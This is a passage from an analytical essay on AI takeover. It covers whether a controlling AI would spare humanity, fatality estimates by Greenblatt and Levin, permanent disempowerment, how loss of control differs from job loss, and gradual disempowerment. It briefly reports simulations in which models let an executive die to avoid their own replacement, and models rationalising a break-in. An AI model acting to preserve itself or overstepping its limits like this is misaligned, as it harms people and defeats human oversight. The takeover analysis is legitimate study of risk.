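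Humanity's chances after a catastrophe are also a poor measure of safety on their own, because a safeguard can reduce the total risk of extinction while the average catastrophe becomes deadlier. Suppose there is an 8% chance of a milder catastrophe, with a 1% risk of extinction if it happens, and a 2% chance of a worse one, with a 20% risk. Together they contribute 0.48% to the total risk of extinction, and the average risk after a catastrophe is 4.8%. A safeguard that prevented every milder catastrophe would lower that contribution to 0.40%, but the average risk after a catastrophe would rise to 20%.

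Well-known optimists and pessimists also disagree about whether people could recover from AI failures. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to compare arguments that guests had made on a popular technology podcast. Yann LeCun, a critic of the *Terminator* comparison, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regarded human extinction as unacceptable and agreed about what current AI could do. They disagreed about how quickly it would improve and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun expects every breakthrough to bring countermeasures, whereas Yampolskiy says that existential risks allow no second chance. People could not recover from extinction, but the RAND study suggests that they could recover from some extraordinarily bad failures, provided they had kept control.

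Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development because doing so would sacrifice large benefits to avoid a very uncertain danger. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic monitoring and investing in AI safety research. The Observatory considers this a wait-and-see approach and calls it irresponsible. Most of Vermeer's measures would be worthwhile even if AI posed no threat of extinction, and they would make a sudden attack harder. They would do much less against an AI that already ran the factories and disease monitoring, so protection against such an AI has to come mainly from safety research and from people's decisions about how much control to give AI systems.

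## Whether machines in control would keep humans alive

An AI that had secured control of the world would no longer need to kill people, but it might have no reason to keep them alive either. In *The Matrix*, the machines keep people alive for energy. *Why are Humans used as Batteries (a power source) in the Matrix?* (Wheeler, 2017) quotes the rebel leader Morpheus, who says the machines live off the electricity in people's bodies and the "25,000 BTUs of body heat" that each person gives off.

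### Humans as a power source

A body can't keep giving off more energy than it gets from food. Someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in

2,000 × 4,184 joules ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 97 watts,

about as much as an old-fashioned light bulb uses. In UC San Diego's *The Human Machine* (2016), a physics lecture, the rounded range is 100 to 150 watts for diets of 2,000 to 3,000 kilocalories. A person who lies still in a pod and keeps a steady weight gives off nearly all of that energy as heat. At 97 watts, it would take about three days to produce Morpheus's 25,000 BTUs.

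Burning the food would release at least as much heat as feeding it to people, and more of that heat could be turned into electricity. A generator needs heat to flow from something hot to something colder, and it can convert less of that heat when the temperature difference is small. With a body at 37°C and surroundings at 10°C, the theoretical limit is about 9%, or roughly 8 watts per person. A power station that burned the same food and converted a third of the heat would get 32 watts. Making the captives pedal would also yield less than the power station, since muscles turn only 18% to 26% of the energy they use into mechanical work. The machines would also have to grow the food under a dark sky.

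Morpheus says the machines combine body heat with "a form of fusion", but fusion alone could power them. Ward, in *Science Behind the Fiction*, suggests that the machines could also have built towers reaching above the clouds, and concludes that they must have wanted humans alive for some other reason. Wheeler guesses that the machines' own laws forbade genocide, and that calling humans a power source was a compromise that prevented a civil war among the machines.

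This is a fan theory about a film, but it raises the right question about real AI. People might be useful as workers until machines could do everything they do. After that, people would survive only if the AI cared about them or somebody else gave it a reason to spare them.

### What an indifferent AI would do

Soares (2023) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI that did not care about people at all would have several reasons to do things that killed them. It could burn plants and animals for energy. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might also build another, which could become a serious rival. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if an AI uses the world's resources for its own ends and doesn't care about us, "we tend to die as a side effect".

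The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who replied to Soares in the comments, thinks a more plausible threat is very rapid industrial growth, which could wreck the climate long before anyone enclosed the Sun.

In *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that an AI with no wish to leave the Earth its sunlight wouldn't do so just because it would lose little. He is responding to the common argument that space is enormous, so an AI could take what it needs elsewhere. The Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's output. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be about $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who would like it.

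Trade might not save people either. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but the textbook example assumes that the workers in both countries continue to exist. When cars replaced horses, horses could still pull carts, but owners sent many of them to slaughter because their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed. Likewise, a superintelligence would gain from keeping human workers only if they produced more than it could produce with the land and sunlight they use. Soares adds that horses are still around today because some people like them.

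All this is convincing for a completely indifferent AI, which is the only case Soares says he was trying to cover. It leaves open how likely complete indifference is.

### The price of sparing people

Christiano estimates that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. Keeping the Earth livable might delay the AI's expansion into space by about a month. Because the universe is expanding, a delay would put some distant galaxies out of reach forever, but they are a minuscule share of the total. Christiano also thinks a very powerful AI could guard against human rivals with less than a trillionth of its resources.

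Keeping humans alive would take so small a share of an AI's resources that a slight preference could decide whether people live. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on many other things they care about only slightly. Christiano argues that minds usually have messy preferences, and that there are many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilization that made it. It might also come to want people dead, and killing them would take just as few resources.

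Yudkowsky calculates that eight billion people at 100 watts each need 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing their food would take much more, because crops capture only a small part of the light, but the total would still be tiny compared with the Sun's output. People produce too little power to be useful as batteries, but for the same reason they need little energy to stay alive. Yudkowsky concludes that the size of the solar system is irrelevant, since an AI that cared about people could look after everyone using the Earth alone, and an AI that didn't care would not do so however much it owned.

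The two sides mostly agree on how much of an AI's resources it would take to keep humans alive, but disagree about whether the AI would care enough to do it. Christiano could accept a 50% chance that an AI would not care at all, but not a 90% chance. One reason is that humans, the only minds of this kind we have been able to observe, care somewhat about the wishes of weaker creatures, even though they were not designed to be kind. But humans are a single example, which is weak evidence about minds that develop in a very different way.

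Training on human behavior might make the example more relevant. *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* argues that very few people would accept human extinction if they had total control, so an AI that allowed it would be a very poor imitation of a person. But companies also train models by rewarding results, which can teach them behavior that no person demonstrated. In Anthropic's simulations, models trained on human writing let an executive die. But because they did so to prevent their own replacement, those tests provide little evidence about whether a model would kill people for almost no gain.

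Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a supplement to their book, that an AI could easily care in the wrong way. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might also want to change them, just as conservationists might remove malaria-carrying mosquitoes from nature if they could. If it wanted people to get what they want, it might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might count worms as people and build a paradise for them instead, because they far outnumber humans. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and think caring about people in the right way is a very narrow target.

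The examples show that slight concern for humans could go wrong in many ways, but not how often it would. In several of them people survive, for instance under an AI that enforces the values of the 2020s forever. The reply is therefore a stronger argument against expecting a good future than against expecting to survive.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In September 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to quantify these risks in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. The estimate assumes that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power, so it excludes the chance that they never do. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI changes them beyond recognition without their informed consent, and defines extinction as a takeover leading to everyone's death within 300 years.

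Greenblatt names three causes of death: industrial expansion, the takeover itself, and AIs that actively want to kill people or do something equivalent to killing them.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high share of people die, including the 15% |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| AIs that want people dead or drastically changed | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

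The figures for the takeover itself apply to cases where industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction. The chances of extinction add up to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the expected share of people who die is

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%,

which Greenblatt rounds to 50%. The 35% is an average over very different outcomes, some with hardly any deaths and others with billions.

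Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and an 80% chance that a slight motive would be enough to spare most people during industrial expansion. Together, these give a 0.85 × 0.80, or about 70%, chance that most people would survive the expansion. Greenblatt raises this to about 75% because the AIs might have a stronger motive or might not want to expand quickly.

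An AI with a slight motive to keep humans alive might still fail to do so if it were so impatient that a month's delay seemed a large loss, or if it never got around to such a small priority. It might also fail if several AIs were racing one another, because a delay of a few days would barely change the total resources they could eventually obtain but might affect which AI gets them. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

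In the comments on the notes, Greenblatt attributes perhaps 40% of an AI's slight motive to spare humans to its own kindness and 60% to trade with others. An AI might spare people because it expects to meet aliens who would reward it for doing so. It might also engage in acausal trade, in which civilizations that can never communicate do each other favors because each predicts that the other will do the same. Nobody has ever observed any of these potential trading partners.

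A reader who found these reasons much less convincing put the chance that the machines would care even slightly at no more than 10% to 15%. If that figure replaces 85%, expansion would spare most people in only about 10% of cases. This disagreement affects the result more than anything else in the calculation.

Another commenter argued that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of your resources on it. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than filling 1% of the pantry with apples. An AI that had to choose between the Earth and one more galaxy might likewise take the galaxy every time. Greenblatt replied that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain a galaxy. That seems right about people, but his reply assumes that an AI would share their reluctance to kill and wouldn't simply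 choose whichever outcome it ranked higher.

The takeover itself could kill anywhere from almost nobody to most people. A weaker AI would be more likely to kill on a large scale, because it would have more trouble securing victory any other way. Failed takeover attempts could also be deadly. Greenblatt takes some comfort in the fact that coups usually kill a small share of a country's people. Commenters objected that coup leaders need people to rule over, whereas an AI may not. However, mass killing would provoke people who could still respond, so an AI might do better to gather power quietly.

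Greenblatt thinks the remaining cause, a wish to kill or change people, is unlikely. Because humans are so prominent in its training, an AI might acquire odd preferences about them, but on reflection it would probably want something less specific.

Greenblatt describes the notes as "pretty low-effort", calls the topic very speculative and left out some of the reasoning because time was short. In a comment on Soares's post, Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and later reduced it to about 20%. After publishing the notes, Greenblatt raised the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people to about 35%. These changes came from further thought about the same question, so the headline figures of 25% and 50% could easily change again. Greenblatt is more confident in rejecting the view that a takeover would be overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone.

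### Few deaths or nearly everyone

The researcher John Clark Levin expects either few deaths or something close to extinction, and thinks outcomes in between are unlikely. He argues that people who learned the oceans were about to boil would fight back as hard as they could. They would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them, and Levin sees few stable situations in which an AI kills billions but tolerates the rest. Defenses also tend to hold until they suddenly fail, as when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals and deaths soar. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill a third or a half of the passengers.

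Levin also doubts that an AI would calmly weigh what it would sacrifice by keeping people alive. Levin thinks that when current models defy people, they usually seem to have lapsed into something like delusion or malice. If that is right, the small sacrifice needed to spare humanity offers less protection than Christiano and Greenblatt suppose. Anthropic found that its models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue a break-in, which fits this view, though those models were still pursuing an ordinary task.

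Levin gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance of extinction or a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo. Given a takeover, Levin expects about 89% of people to die. That figure follows if we leave out the 63%, count everyone as dead in the 29% and assume that half of humanity dies in the 8%:

(29 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ 37 ≈ 89%.

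The cases with few deaths seem to be ones in which AI never takes over. If AI does take over, Levin expects 89% of people to die and Greenblatt expects 50%, so they disagree more about what follows a takeover than the talk of two extremes suggests. Levin also groups a small captive population with extinction, although a captive population would be closer to the film's outcome.

The argument about resistance is good if people can still fight when the damage begins, but much weaker if they have already lost that ability, as they do in *AI 2027*. An AI with secure control could put people in shelters before it wrecked the climate. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay it by less than a month. Disasters can also kill many people without killing everyone. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population in the 14th century. Unlike a plague, though, an AI might pursue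 the survivors if it saw them as a threat.

Yudkowsky and Soares think survival is too unlikely to change how they talk about the danger. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* compares their book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A miracle cure might leave the friend alive but paralyzed, but nobody would mention that in the warning. The comparison works if survival would take a miracle. On Greenblatt's numbers, each person would have a roughly even chance of surviving, so the title would be false as a prediction, though the risk of death would still be a strong reason not to drink the poison.

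### Comfortable lives without power

Suppose an AI kept people alive and gave them good food, excellent doctors and interesting hobbies, but they could never again change any of its decisions. People disagree about whether this would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith gave a 95% chance that the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity would be an existential catastrophe, while the median superforecaster gave 40%.

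The answer greatly affects estimates of the risk. If the chance of an AI takeover were 10%, Greenblatt's figures would imply a 2.5% chance of extinction. Someone who counted every takeover as an existential catastrophe would put the risk at 10%, while someone with the same forecast who counted only extinction would put it at 2.5%.

The case for calm is that most people already have almost no influence over the world. A farmer under a dictatorship has no say in how the country is run, and even in a democracy a single vote hardly ever decides an election. Many people get most of what they value from their families, friends and work. If an AI cured their diseases and ended poverty, billions of them might live better than they do today. A commenter on Soares's post argued that most people care far more about whether they and their loved ones will be killed than about who controls the universe's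 resources. Soares guesses that most people would change their minds on reflection, but gives no evidence.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that confining humanity to a "terrarium" would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale, because people could have filled the stars with "love and laughter and life". How much this loss matters depends on how much we owe to people who would never exist. Someone who cares mainly about people already alive could accept that the loss is real and still consider a pleasant terrarium a fairly good outcome.

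Another objection to the terrarium is that its comfort would last only as long as the AI continued to provide it. If the AI changed its mind or made a mistake, nobody could do anything about it. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still not free, because the master could become cruel at any time. A dictator's subjects can hope to outlive or overthrow the dictator, but an AI might not age, and if humans were permanently disempowered, no revolt could succeed.

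People would also lose the ability to correct their own moral mistakes. If machines had taken over in 1700 and preserved the values of that time, slavery might still be legal in much of the world. We probably hold some beliefs that our descendants would be ashamed of, and an AI that preserved our values might never let them act on that shame.

Given these objections, comfortable disempowerment would be a catastrophe if it were permanent, even for someone with no interest in other galaxies. It would still be far better than extinction, because people would be alive and might be happy. The comparison with an ordinary citizen's lack of influence fails because citizens can change things together even when none can alone. People who had chosen to let an AI run the world and could take the job back would not have lost control, even if their daily lives were much the same as under permanent disempowerment.

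## How loss of control differs from job loss

People can give a lot of work to machines without losing control of them. Cities that replaced their lamplighters with electric lights put people out of work, but they could still switch the lights off. People could lose both their jobs to AI and their control over it, and those who talk about AI "replacing" humans could mean either.

### A firm without staff

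Suppose an insurance company dismisses its 200 claims handlers and gives their work to AI agents, which read each claim, check the evidence, negotiate with repair shops and send the payment. The handlers have lost their wages and perhaps a career they liked, but the company still controls how claims are handled. If the agents start rejecting valid claims, customers complain, and a manager who used to handle claims can see what is wrong. The company can change the agents' instructions, switch to another supplier or hire people back.

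Several things would have to change before this became loss of control. The company would have to stop noticing mistakes, perhaps because everyone who had handled claims had retired. It would have to run out of alternatives, because its competitors had automated too and nobody had trained a claims handler in years. Stopping the agents would have to be intolerable, perhaps because two million customers relied on them and the repair shops' agents would not deal with anybody else. Even then, a regulator could close the company and a court could order it to pay. Society would lose control only if regulators and courts also became unable to judge or overrule the agents.

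People can also lose control of AI systems without losing their jobs. Suppose the company keeps all 200 handlers and has each of them approve 400 of the agents' decisions a day. That leaves 72 seconds per claim in an eight-hour day, and most handlers would probably soon approve nearly everything. Everyone would still have a job, but the company would have lost much of its ability to catch errors.

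The legal paper *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) describes a newsletter business in which software could collect news, find customers and deliver the product. Most automated tools stop when they finish a task, but this business could run for as long as its machines did. It might never employ anyone, in which case there would be no one to lay off, and its owner could still close it.

### The two concerns compared

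| | Job loss | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| What people lose | Wages, and often status and purpose | The ability to correct, stop or replace AI systems |
| Who decides | Employers, within the law | AI systems, in practice, even if people still sign the papers |
| Whether people can reverse it | Usually, though often too late for the worker | Only with great difficulty, if at all |
| What would help | Income support, retraining, new jobs | Oversight, working backups, trained staff, limits on what AI may decide |
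| What evidence exists | Payroll records, job advertisements, surveys | Mostly arguments and simulations, plus a few incidents |

Employers sometimes change their minds about automation. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that in some studies, about a third of the companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision. This is reassuring about control because it shows that those companies could still choose, but a dismissed 58-year-old may never find a comparable job, even if the company later hires somebody else.

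Job loss and loss of control need mostly different remedies. A generous income for everyone would solve much of the insurance workers' problem, but it would not help anyone correct the agents. People could keep the agents under control with a perfectly reliable off switch, but that would not restore the lost jobs.

### What the employment figures show

Call centers are one of the clearest places to look for job loss, because chatbots can do some of the same work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 analysis by a workforce data firm, puts employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year over year in each of the latest eight quarters, and in no other quarter since 2009. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call center jobs used to grow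 in step with other office jobs, but after ChatGPT appeared, their number stalled or fell while other office jobs kept growing.

This pattern suggests that AI is part of the cause, though timing alone can't show how much. Fortune reports that call center employment is still growing in some places overseas, and the economist Emma Harrington suggests this is because AI makes it easier to trade labor between countries that speak different languages. Some of the jobs lost in rich countries may therefore have moved abroad, but relocation can't be the whole explanation because it doesn't reduce the world total. Among workers in the middle-income countries who change jobs, only 10.8% reach better-paid work in areas such as technical support or software. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

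Young workers show a similar pattern. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell 16% in relative terms, even after adjusting for firm-wide shocks. Employment of experienced workers in those occupations was stable. The declines were concentrated where AI does the task itself rather than helping a person do it, as one would expect if AI were responsible.

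Estimates for the whole economy are much less certain. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would have predicted. They think companies are mostly not hiring, rather than dismissing people, and warn that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may explain some of the gap.

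Companies openly blame fewer layoffs on AI. The investment bank Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 since May 2023, including about 1,200 in October 2026, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). That averages about 5,000 a month, while US employers dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. The count depends on what companies choose to say, and it leaves out people they never hired. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with 319,000 new construction jobs building data centers, though few laid-off customer service workers can quickly retrain as electricians.

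Economic growth could also be making these figures look better than they should. Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026) reports that Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns. If that pattern holds, the next recession will be a better test of AI's effect on jobs than 2026.

The Census Bureau estimates that about a quarter of US businesses use AI. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Smith, 2026) reports that two thirds of firms in a May 2026 Texas survey said they used it, up from 40% two years earlier. The surveys cover different firms, and neither figure measures how much those firms let AI decide. A company that uses a chatbot to edit its emails counts as an AI user, and so does a company that AI runs without any staff.

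The decline in workers' share of US income, which people often cite as proof that AI is taking over the economy, began long before ChatGPT. Pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and the year is on track to be the first since 1929 in which workers receive less than half. A narrower measure, limited to nonfarm businesses, fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, according to Phillips (2026) in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. Most of that fall came before 2010. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, reports that the economist Gregory Daco likewise thinks recent productivity gains predate AI.

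AI may still have contributed to the latest drop in workers' share of income, possibly without replacing anybody. If workers earn $50 of $100 in total income and the AI boom adds $1 of profit for chipmakers, workers' share falls to 49.5% even though their pay has not changed.

AI probably contributed to the loss of call center jobs and to weaker hiring of young people in occupations exposed to it. It can't explain most of the long fall in workers' share of income, and nobody yet knows how much of the white-collar gap it explains. None of these figures is evidence of loss of control, since employers made the decisions and could hire people again.

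### How one could lead to the other

Enough job loss might still lead to loss of control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence by handing work and decisions to AI in many small steps, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, states and cultures mostly give people a good deal of what they want. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another is that these institutions can't function without people. The researchers think we overlook this second reason because we have never seen a society that could function without people.

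A coffee company needs farmers, drivers, baristas and customers, and the customers can afford coffee mainly because they have jobs. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs police officers to follow orders, and they may refuse to shoot their neighbors.

AI could remove companies' and governments' need for people one role at a time. A company that kept human managers might lose to one that let AI make decisions faster, and a country that relied on human officers might fear losing a war. As machines did more of the work, governments would collect more of their taxes from AI profits and less from wages. They would then have less to lose by neglecting schools or ignoring protests, and AI surveillance could help them stop protests before they began.

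The damage in one institution could spread to others. Companies that had grown rich from AI could pay for lobbying and advertising that made it easier to replace more people, and voters who got their news from AI might come to see this as natural. Even if nobody planned this and each AI system did exactly what its owner asked, people as a whole could lose the ability to change society's direction.

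Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people live well on investments or government payments, but their share of economic power shrinks toward zero. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path from losing jobs to being unable to meet basic needs.

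The argument's most useful point may be that the usual remedy for job loss, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, could weaken people's control over the government, even though it would prevent a great deal of hardship. The state would get its revenue from AI companies instead of workers, so it would depend less on its people while they came to depend on it for income.

The argument also suggests that today's wages are a poor warning sign. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation, while people are still needed for the remaining tasks, then collapse before machines can do everything. High wages in 2026 would therefore fit the model about as well as low wages. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking other indicators, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision.

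### Oil states as a test

No country has automated most of its work, so the closest evidence comes from states that depend on oil revenue. Their governments need citizens' labor and taxes less than most governments do, and Kulveit and colleagues think this makes it easier for them to ignore the public and buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

*Position* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that countries should pass a tax on AI before their governments lose interest in citizens' needs. But it claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about the two Gulf states. Many Saudi citizens live comfortably and pay no income tax, yet they can't vote out their king. Their situation is closer to the milder version of disempowerment than to the harsher one.

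Norway is a counterexample. It earns a lot from oil and remains one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. Rich democracies might likewise stay democratic if AI replaced most workers. But Norway still needs its people to teach, nurse and serve in the army, so it is only a partial test of what would happen if AI did that work too.

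The American figures are also a reason for caution. Workers' share of business income was higher in 1960 than it is now, but many Black Americans could not vote until the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Political rights don't simply rise and fall with that share, at least when it moves by ten or fifteen percentage points. No historical case shows what would happen if it approached zero.

### Ownership

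One objection is that people own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all the income from their work goes to their owners. If they did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. On this view, a few people would probably become extremely powerful, which is alarming but would not disempower everyone.

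Owning property protects people's influence only if that property grows as fast as the economy. Suppose an AI-driven economy grows by 20% a year and a family's savings grow by 5%. After 20 years, the family is more than two and a half times as rich, but its share of the economy has fallen by 93%. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. One reply in the notes is that a highly capable AI could invest on a family's behalf. That works for people who have something to invest, but many have almost nothing except their wages.

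The interviewer Rob Wiblin put the ownership objection to one of Kulveit's coauthors, who thinks competition would cause a race to the bottom even if everyone had an AI perfectly aligned with their wishes. This is plausible for a small business that must automate or close, but harder to believe of the most powerful people. According to the notes, it is unclear why the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of a few AI companies would all let themselves lose power, when they could ask a truthful AI what was about to happen and are few enough to make a deal. The notes include a guess that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

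If a few dozen people kept control of AI, most of humanity might be no better off than under machine rule. But this would be a dictatorship using powerful AI rather than an AI takeover, because people would still be in control. The remedies would also differ, since making AI more obedient would help against a takeover but might strengthen the dictators.

### Votes, laws and strikes

People would also keep their political rights. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, answers the worry about disempowerment by noting that humans would still elect representatives and regulate AI. An AI system today can't vote or hold property in its own name. In a scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), robots join the workforce as legal persons, become the main producers and consumers, and eventually outnumber human voters.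 That scenario would require legal changes that today's voters could refuse.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue while mattering less and less. Politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, to write those laws and to explain existing ones. The British monarchy shows that formal power can remain after real power is gone. Britain's tax office still collects money in the King's name, but he has no say in how the government spends it. The monarchy does not show that rulers can lose power without noticing, because Parliament fought a war against Charles I and had him beheaded.

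In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks the whole argument treats people as too passive. The argument includes feedback that makes things worse but hardly any that would slow them down, such as protest, new parties or violent conflict. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. The people whose jobs AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and China's government controls companies more tightly.

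This is a good reason to doubt a smooth worldwide slide into powerlessness, but a weaker reason to expect resistance to succeed. The machine-breakers lost, and the writers could win concessions because the studios still needed them. A strike puts no economic pressure on employers who don't need the strikers' work. Countries that resisted could also fall behind those that didn't, although large countries could agree on common limits.

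The best time to resist would therefore be while employers and governments still depend on people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues nearly the opposite, that a slow problem leaves time to respond later, with better information and better AI to help. Waiting is sensible for details such as the right tax rate, but riskier for protections that people might later be too weak to demand, such as a rule that humans must be able to overrule an AI system that decides on benefits or arrests. Kulveit and colleagues recommend rules like this, along with taxes on AI revenue. But they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

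Their case describes well what people could lose along with their jobs. It is much less convincing as a forecast that everyone will lose power, because it doesn't show that competition would overcome the efforts of owners, voters and leaders to keep power.

### What the public fears

Americans are more likely to expect AI to take jobs than to expect it to end humanity. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 71% of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024, while 5% expected more jobs and 10% expected little difference (Pew Research Center, 2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, 53% of Americans said they worried AI could put them or someone in their household out of work (Reuters, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, 2026). Job loss was also the top fear in an Anthropic survey,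 at 64%, The Decoder reported.

A poll for the magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters about both loss of control and job loss between May 29 and June 3, 2026. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), the magazine reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely did not put AI in their top two.

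Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives. Some people may also call extinction "likely" in a survey without believing it the way they believe their rent is due. The voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, which the magazine describes as the two most exposed to AI.

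The wording makes these results hard to compare. "Fewer jobs" covers anything from a slight decline to mass unemployment, while extinction is the most extreme outcome possible. Some other questions about extinction don't measure how likely people think it is. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 adult US citizens to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war, an answer they could give even if they thought extinction almost impossible.

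None of these questions covers a future in which humans lose control to AI but survive. Someone who expected machines to run the world and keep everyone comfortable could truthfully answer that extinction was unlikely, and the poll would not record their fear of losing control.

### Extinct or merely obsolete

In the fall of 2026, mathematicians had reason to think about both loss of control and job loss. On September 8, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon publicly accused OpenAI and Anthropic of risking human extinction. The same day, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On October 6, the company released hundreds more mathematical manuscripts. The mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin said the release had "annihilated" his field.

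In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) rejects both fears. Klainerman argues that the fear of extinction depends on the assumption that machines will keep improving themselves without human help. Existing systems improve only within a framework people designed, toward goals people chose, and nobody has explained what a machine would have to optimize to discover calculus or general relativity.

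The argument that AI won't make mathematicians obsolete is that mathematics is more than proving theorems. In the 1820s, Niels Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why, using the symmetries of the solutions. His explanation transformed algebra, while mathematicians largely forgot Abel's proof. Klainerman thinks that even if machines proved every theorem, people would still decide which questions matter and build the theories that make sense of the answers.

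Both replies rely heavily on the claim that AI has not shown it can invent new concepts. Dana Moshkovitz described the Unique Games proof as a completely new construction, which is some evidence against that claim, although a new construction is not yet a new theory like Galois's. Even if Klainerman is right, the claim is a weaker argument against extinction than against job loss among mathematicians, because an AI system might be able to hack a power grid or deceive a government without inventing new mathematical concepts. Mathematicians could still lose jobs too, since universities could decide to employ far fewer of them even if those who remained did the most creative work.

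Klainerman's more practical worry is that mathematicians could keep their jobs but lose control of their subject, because AI can produce papers much faster than people can understand them. Klainerman proposes that researchers direct the AI, judge the results and take responsibility for them, and that a consortium of universities and funders provide AI tools that keep unpublished ideas private. These measures would do more to protect mathematicians' authority than their numbers. Mathematicians can at least have a computer check a formal proof, but the insurance company has no comparable way to check whether its agents have treated a customer fairly.

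## Whether takeover is mere speculation

Critics often dismiss the idea of takeover as speculation because most of the evidence about it consists of arguments and simulations. Some mean that the probabilities people give for it are worthless, and others mean that nobody could ever test the claim. Still others think that people repeat the story because it helps AI companies, or that it distracts from the harm AI does now. A critic can be right about one of these objections and wrong about the rest.

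### The September 2026 warnings

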